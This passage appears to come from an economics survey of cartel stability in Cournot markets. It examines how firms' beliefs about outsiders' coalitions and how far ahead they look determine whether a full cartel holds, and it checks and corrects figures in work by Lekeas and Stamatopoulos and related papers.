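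The approach also doesn't determine what happens once the full cartel fails. Suppose one of ten firms has left, and a member of the remaining cartel of nine applies the same equal odds to its eight partners. It expects 0.0207 from leaving and earns 0.0123 by staying, so it leaves too. Firms with these beliefs would not form the partial cartel predicted by Bloch and by Ray and Vohra.

The results for ten and eleven firms are close enough to depend on small details of the model. If the firm that leaves could see the outsiders' structure before setting its output, it would adjust its output to each case and expect slightly more profit. With eleven firms it would expect 0.0229 instead of 0.0226 and would leave, so the first stable cartel would have twelve members.

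### Why large cartels hold

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove, as their main theorem, that the core is nonempty in any large enough industry. In 2012 they found that the minimum under the logit rule is eleven firms. Their 2014 version gives twelve, because it calculates that in an industry of eleven a lone firm would expect a profit of 0.02273, just above its 0.02272 share of the joint profit. Their own formulas give 0.0226 for the lone firm's profit, so eleven appears to be correct.

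Their proof is by induction on the number of firms. A group of s firms in an industry of n + 1 faces as many outsiders as a group of s − 1 in an industry of n, so the two groups have the same worth. But the group of s receives a larger share of the cartel's profit, so if the smaller group does not gain by leaving, the larger group doesn't either.

This argument does not cover a lone firm, because there is no smaller group to compare it with. The proof compares it with a group of zero firms, whose worth it sets to zero. If this step were valid, the stability of the cartel of two would imply that the cartel of three is also stable, but with equal odds it is not.

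The theorem is still true. A firm that knew it would face l coalitions would stay if 1/(l + 2)² ≤ 1/(4n), or equivalently if l ≥ 2√n − 2. When outsiders group at random, the average number of coalitions grows roughly like n/log n, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n. In an industry of twenty firms, seven outside coalitions are enough to deter a firm from leaving alone, and random grouping produces nearly eight on average. The logit probabilities differ from equal odds by at most about 13 percent, so the same reasoning applies to them.

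That last step depends on how large the profits in the exponent are. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos put profits into the logit rule directly, and their threshold assumes a market in which (a − c)²/b equals 1. If it equals 100, the exponents are a hundred times larger, and the rule strongly favours the groupings that are most profitable for outsiders, those with about two coalitions. A lone firm then expects a profit of 0.0294 with eleven firms and 0.0138 with twenty, in the usual units, and leaves in both cases. The full cartel becomes stable only in a still larger industry. The threshold of eleven therefore depends on the units of money as much as on the firms' limited reasoning, and a usable version of the rule would need an estimate of how strongly outsiders respond to profit.

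Demand matters too. In their 2014 version, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos work with demand of the form Q = 1 − p^β and a unit cost of zero, where β = 1 is the straight line. They report these thresholds:

| β | Shape of demand | Firms needed for a stable full cartel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Convex | 3 |
| 0.9 | Convex | 9 |
| 1.1 | Concave | 15 |
| 1.5 | Concave | 42 |
| 2.0 | Concave | 205 |

The reason is how quickly competition reduces a seller's profit. With k sellers, each earns β/(βk + 1)^(1 + 1/β). For large k, this falls like 1/k³ when β is 0.5, like 1/k² when demand is linear (β = 1) and like 1/k^1.5 when β is 2. When β is 2, a firm still earns a decent profit in a crowded market, so the prospect of many rivals is a weak deterrent to leaving a cartel. A full cartel of a hundred firms is stable if a firm that leaves expects at least 11 outside coalitions when β is 0.5, 18 when it is 1, and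 31 when it is 2.

### More pessimistic beliefs

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's second theorem compares two sets of beliefs about how many coalitions the outsiders will form. Suppose that, for every number j, the second beliefs give no greater chance than the first of facing j coalitions or fewer. The second distribution then first-order dominates the first, and the second beliefs are more pessimistic because more rivals mean lower profits. In this case, every division of profits that is stable under the first beliefs is also stable under the second.

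With linear demand, the pessimist has a lower t because 1/(l + 1) falls as l rises, so every group expects less from leaving and objects to fewer divisions. The 2014 version extends this result to any market where the price falls at a constant or increasing rate as sales grow.

Beliefs that all outsiders will stand alone dominate all others, so the gamma core contains the core under any other beliefs. The theorem also lets Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extend their result for large industries to every firm more pessimistic than the logit rule, but it does not guarantee the result for more optimistic firms. The equilibrium forecast for industries of five or more firms is relatively optimistic, since it has outsiders forming one, two or three coalitions, while random grouping would produce several more.

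### Admissible beliefs

Stamatopoulos (2019), in *Cooperative games with externalities and probabilistic coalitional beliefs*, drops the logit rule and allows any probabilities. The gamma rule is then the special case in which a group is certain that outsiders stand alone, and the delta rule is the case in which it is certain that they unite. The theory covers Cournot markets with constant unit costs, as well as some contests and cost-sharing problems. In all of these, a player's payoff is its own action multiplied by a function of the total of everyone's actions.

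With three players, the core is non-empty if a lone player thinks it unlikely enough that the other two will unite. In the Cournot market, this holds for probabilities up to 43.5 percent. The limit is slightly lower, at 3/7 (about 42.9 percent), for a firm that can see the coalition structure before choosing its output.

For larger games, Stamatopoulos restricts how beliefs change as players are added. Beliefs are admissible if, whenever the number of players rises from n to n + 1, a group's expected worth falls to n/(n + 1) of its previous value or less. An equal share of the full cartel's profit falls to exactly that fraction. A group that didn't gain by leaving the smaller cartel therefore cannot gain by leaving the larger one, and the core stays non-empty at every size.

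Requiring beliefs to be admissible comes close to assuming the result. In a three-firm Cournot industry, a firm that sees a 40 percent chance that the other two will unite expects a profit of 0.0816 from leaving the cartel. Admissibility then caps its expected profit from leaving at 0.245/n in any larger industry of n firms, just below the 0.25/n it earns in the cartel. With ten firms, the cap is equivalent to expecting about 4.4 outside coalitions. Equal-odds beliefs aren't admissible, because the expected profit from leaving under them is too high with three firms and falls too slowly up to five, though it falls fast enough after that.

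The definition needs an independent reason to expect beliefs to follow this pattern. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) argue that outsiders find it harder to coordinate on large coalitions when there are more of them, so a group should give such coalitions less weight as the industry grows. This difficulty is plausible when twenty firms have to negotiate one agreement, but the equilibrium models leave it out.

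The same paper extends admissible beliefs to all games with identical players in which mergers always help outsiders or always hurt them. Where mergers hurt outsiders, as when firms form associations that lower their members' costs, the requirement is reversed, and a group must give less weight to outsiders staying separate as their number grows. The group must therefore expect outsiders to coordinate better when there are more of them. This conflicts with the coordination argument, so the result is less convincing for these games.

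### Beliefs without probabilities

A firm may not be able to assign probabilities to what outsiders will do. For the same class of games, *The Core of Aggregative Cooperative Games with Externalities* (Stamatopoulos 2015) shows that a group of s of the n players still loses nothing by staying if it expects outsiders to form at least n/s − 1 coalitions.

A group of s of the n firms can get s/n of the monopoly profit by staying. If it leaves and l coalitions form outside, it is one of l + 1 equal sellers and gets 1/(l + 1) of an industry profit that cannot exceed the monopoly level. Leaving is therefore not profitable when l + 1 is at least n/s. This always holds for a group with at least half of the firms, so such a group never gains by leaving, whatever it believes about the outsiders.

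In a linear Cournot market, the condition is stricter than necessary because industry profit also falls when the cartel breaks up. In an industry of ten firms, the general rule requires a lone firm that leaves to expect nine coalitions among the outsiders, which is the gamma assumption, but five are enough to deter it. For a pair of firms, the rule requires four outside coalitions, but three are enough.

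Stamatopoulos also considers games in which a coalition's size matters, as it does when each firm's unit cost rises with its output. A group of s of the n firms then has no reason to leave if it expects the outsiders to form at least n − 2s + 1 coalitions. With that many outside coalitions, none can be larger than the group, and the largest coalition earns the least per member because its members hold back their output the most.

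### Can the beliefs be so wrong?

These models do not require a firm's probabilities to match what outsiders do. In an industry of twenty firms, a firm with equal-odds beliefs expects to earn 0.0107 by leaving the cartel, so it stays and earns 0.0125. If it left anyway and chose the best output given its beliefs, and the outsiders then reacted as in the sequential equilibrium, it would earn 0.0232, nearly twice its share of the cartel. In that case the cartel holds only because its members misjudge how the others would react.

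Lekeas and Stamatopoulos accept this and describe the probabilities as a rule of thumb for players who cannot deduce the equilibrium. Members of a stable cartel have no occasion to correct mistaken beliefs, because as long as nobody leaves, they don't see how the others would react.

But a small doubt would be enough to make them leave. Suppose the firm in the industry of twenty gives some weight to the equilibrium forecast, in which the outsiders form three coalitions, and spreads the rest equally over all groupings. It leaves if that weight exceeds about 8 percent. With eleven firms, half a percent is enough. A firm with a competent adviser would probably give the forecast at least 8 percent, so a belief in equal odds explains the stability of a cartel of twenty only if no member has seriously considered the strategic problem.

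A second difficulty is that these firms cannot predict who will join whom, yet they can solve the Cournot equilibrium for every possible number of rivals. The outsiders must also know how much the group that left will sell, which they could work out only if they knew its beliefs. In defence of the model, firms set output repeatedly and see the resulting price, so they have many chances to learn how rivals respond, but they rarely see a cartel break up.

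The argument from computation is weaker in this market because only the number of coalitions affects a firm's profit. A firm facing nine outsiders therefore has to consider just nine cases. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point this out and use it to simplify their formulas. A firm that can average over 21,147 groupings can also follow the equilibrium rule, which only requires it to count the coalitions that have formed and the firms still undecided.

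The observation also undermines the choice of equal odds. A firm that sees only nine relevant cases, and doesn't know which is likelier, might give each the same probability. It would put the chance of facing a single rival cartel at one in nine, whereas equal odds for every grouping put it at one in 21,147. If firms weight the cases equally, the full cartel fails in every industry of three to 35 firms and first holds at 36. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say their results survive without the counts K(l), and the full cartel does still hold in a large enough industry. But the threshold rises from eleven firms to 36 merely because the firm describes its ignorance differently.

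Who joins whom matters when costs differ or products are imperfect substitutes. The number of cases is then large, and the argument from computation is strongest. But the theorems do not cover those markets, because they all assume identical players. Stamatopoulos calls this the biggest shortcoming of the 2015 analysis, and in 2019 still names games with unequal players as the biggest challenge ahead.

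Uncertainty about the bargaining rules is a better reason to assign probabilities to outsiders' reactions. Whether outsiders unite, form pairs or act alone depends on whether agreements are permanent and on who may propose what. A firm in a cartel may not know which rules will apply after a break-up, so it could be perfectly rational and still uncertain about how outsiders will react. Its probabilities should then cover only the reactions that plausible rules produce, which are far fewer than all possible groupings.

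### Looking a few moves ahead

Firms might also follow the consequences of a move for only a few steps, rather than reasoning through to an equilibrium. At the extreme, a firm considers only the immediate result. Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, study players who expect no reaction to their moves and give a condition under which a stable coalition structure exists.

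Three Cournot firms with equal shares have no stable structure under such expectations. One firm leaves the full cartel, expecting the other two to stay together, but they then split up. Once all three stand alone, they gain by forming the full cartel again, and the cycle repeats.

Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Stability of networks under level-K farsightedness*, let foresight vary between this extreme and full foresight. They study networks that change one link at a time. Two players must both agree to form a link, but either can cut it. Players can look K moves ahead, and they make a move if it starts a sequence of at most K moves that ends in a network they prefer to the current one, regardless of the networks in between.

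A set of networks is stable if it meets three conditions. First, anyone who departs from the set risks ending up no better off within the horizon. Second, sequences of such moves lead back into the set from any network outside it. Third, no smaller set meets the first two conditions.

One of their examples shows how the outcome can depend on how far ahead players look. Three players can form links, each of which costs both of its players 1. Every player receives 3 once all three links exist and nothing before then. The complete network is therefore worth 1 to each player, but the first link on its own brings a loss. Players who look one move ahead never form the first link, while players who look three moves ahead can foresee the complete network from the start. With ten players, the complete network has 45 links, so players would need to look 45 moves ahead to foresee it.

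Herings and colleagues prove that a stable set exists for every horizon. In the final version, *Stability of networks under horizon-K farsightedness* (2019), they also show that the networks stable for short-sighted players almost always include a set that is stable for players with any longer horizon. More foresight can therefore rule out some of the networks predicted for short-sighted players while keeping others.

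A firm with a short horizon predicts the next few moves precisely but knows nothing about what follows, whereas a firm in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's model assigns probabilities to all the final outcomes but cannot tell which will occur.

*Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation* (Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch, 2022) applies the idea to Cournot firms that share research. Every extra firm in a connected group lowers each member's unit cost by the same amount, as in Bloch's model of associations. With full foresight, about three quarters of the firms form one group and the rest form another, the same sizes as in Bloch's sequential game. Short-sighted firms form two groups of nearly equal size.

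Their example with eight firms shows how short-sighted firms get there. The payoffs are nine times each firm's output, and profit rises with output:

| Group sizes | Payoff per member |
|---|---|
| 8 | 50 |
| 6 and 2 | 56 and 20 |
| 5, 2 and 1 | 57, 30 and 21 |
| 5 and 3 | 53 and 35 |
| 4, 3 and 1 | 52, 43 and 25 |

In a group of six, excluding one member raises the payoff of each of the others from 56 to 57. The excluded firm then joins the pair, which raises the payoff of each of those three firms to 35 and lowers that of each of the five to 53. The process stops there because excluding another member would leave the remaining four with 52 each, and admitting the other three firms would leave everyone with 50.

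Mauleon and colleagues prove that the nearly equal division is a stable set on its own whenever firms look two or more moves ahead, while the division into three quarters and one quarter fails the first test. Bloch's prediction for research groups therefore seems to hold only if firms look much further ahead than a couple of moves.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), a paper on climate treaties, uses a similar horizon. A country goes along with a planned sequence of steps only if, at the end of its horizon, it gets at least what it would get alone. A one-step horizon means the country is short-sighted. With two steps, the only real condition is that two countries earn at least as much together as apart. Three Cournot firms would fail this test, because two of them lose money by merging. They would pass with a horizon of three steps, because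 a full cartel is profitable.

None of these papers applies a limited horizon to the cartels that Bloch, and Ray and Vohra, predict, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a firm expects the other members to leave one by one after it does, and can foresee h moves, including its own. In an industry of three firms, it needs h = 2 to see that leaving the full cartel lowers its profit, and in an industry of four it needs h = 3.

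In an industry of ten firms, the first firm to leave can have any horizon, however short. It expects the other nine to stay together, as they do in equilibrium, and leaves to earn 1/9. The other nine have to look much further ahead. A member that leaves expects to earn 1/(h + 3)² after h moves, compared with 1/81 if it stays. The two profits are equal at six moves, so it prefers to stay only if it can look seven moves ahead. With a shorter horizon, members leave one after another until all ten firms compete and earn 1/121 each.
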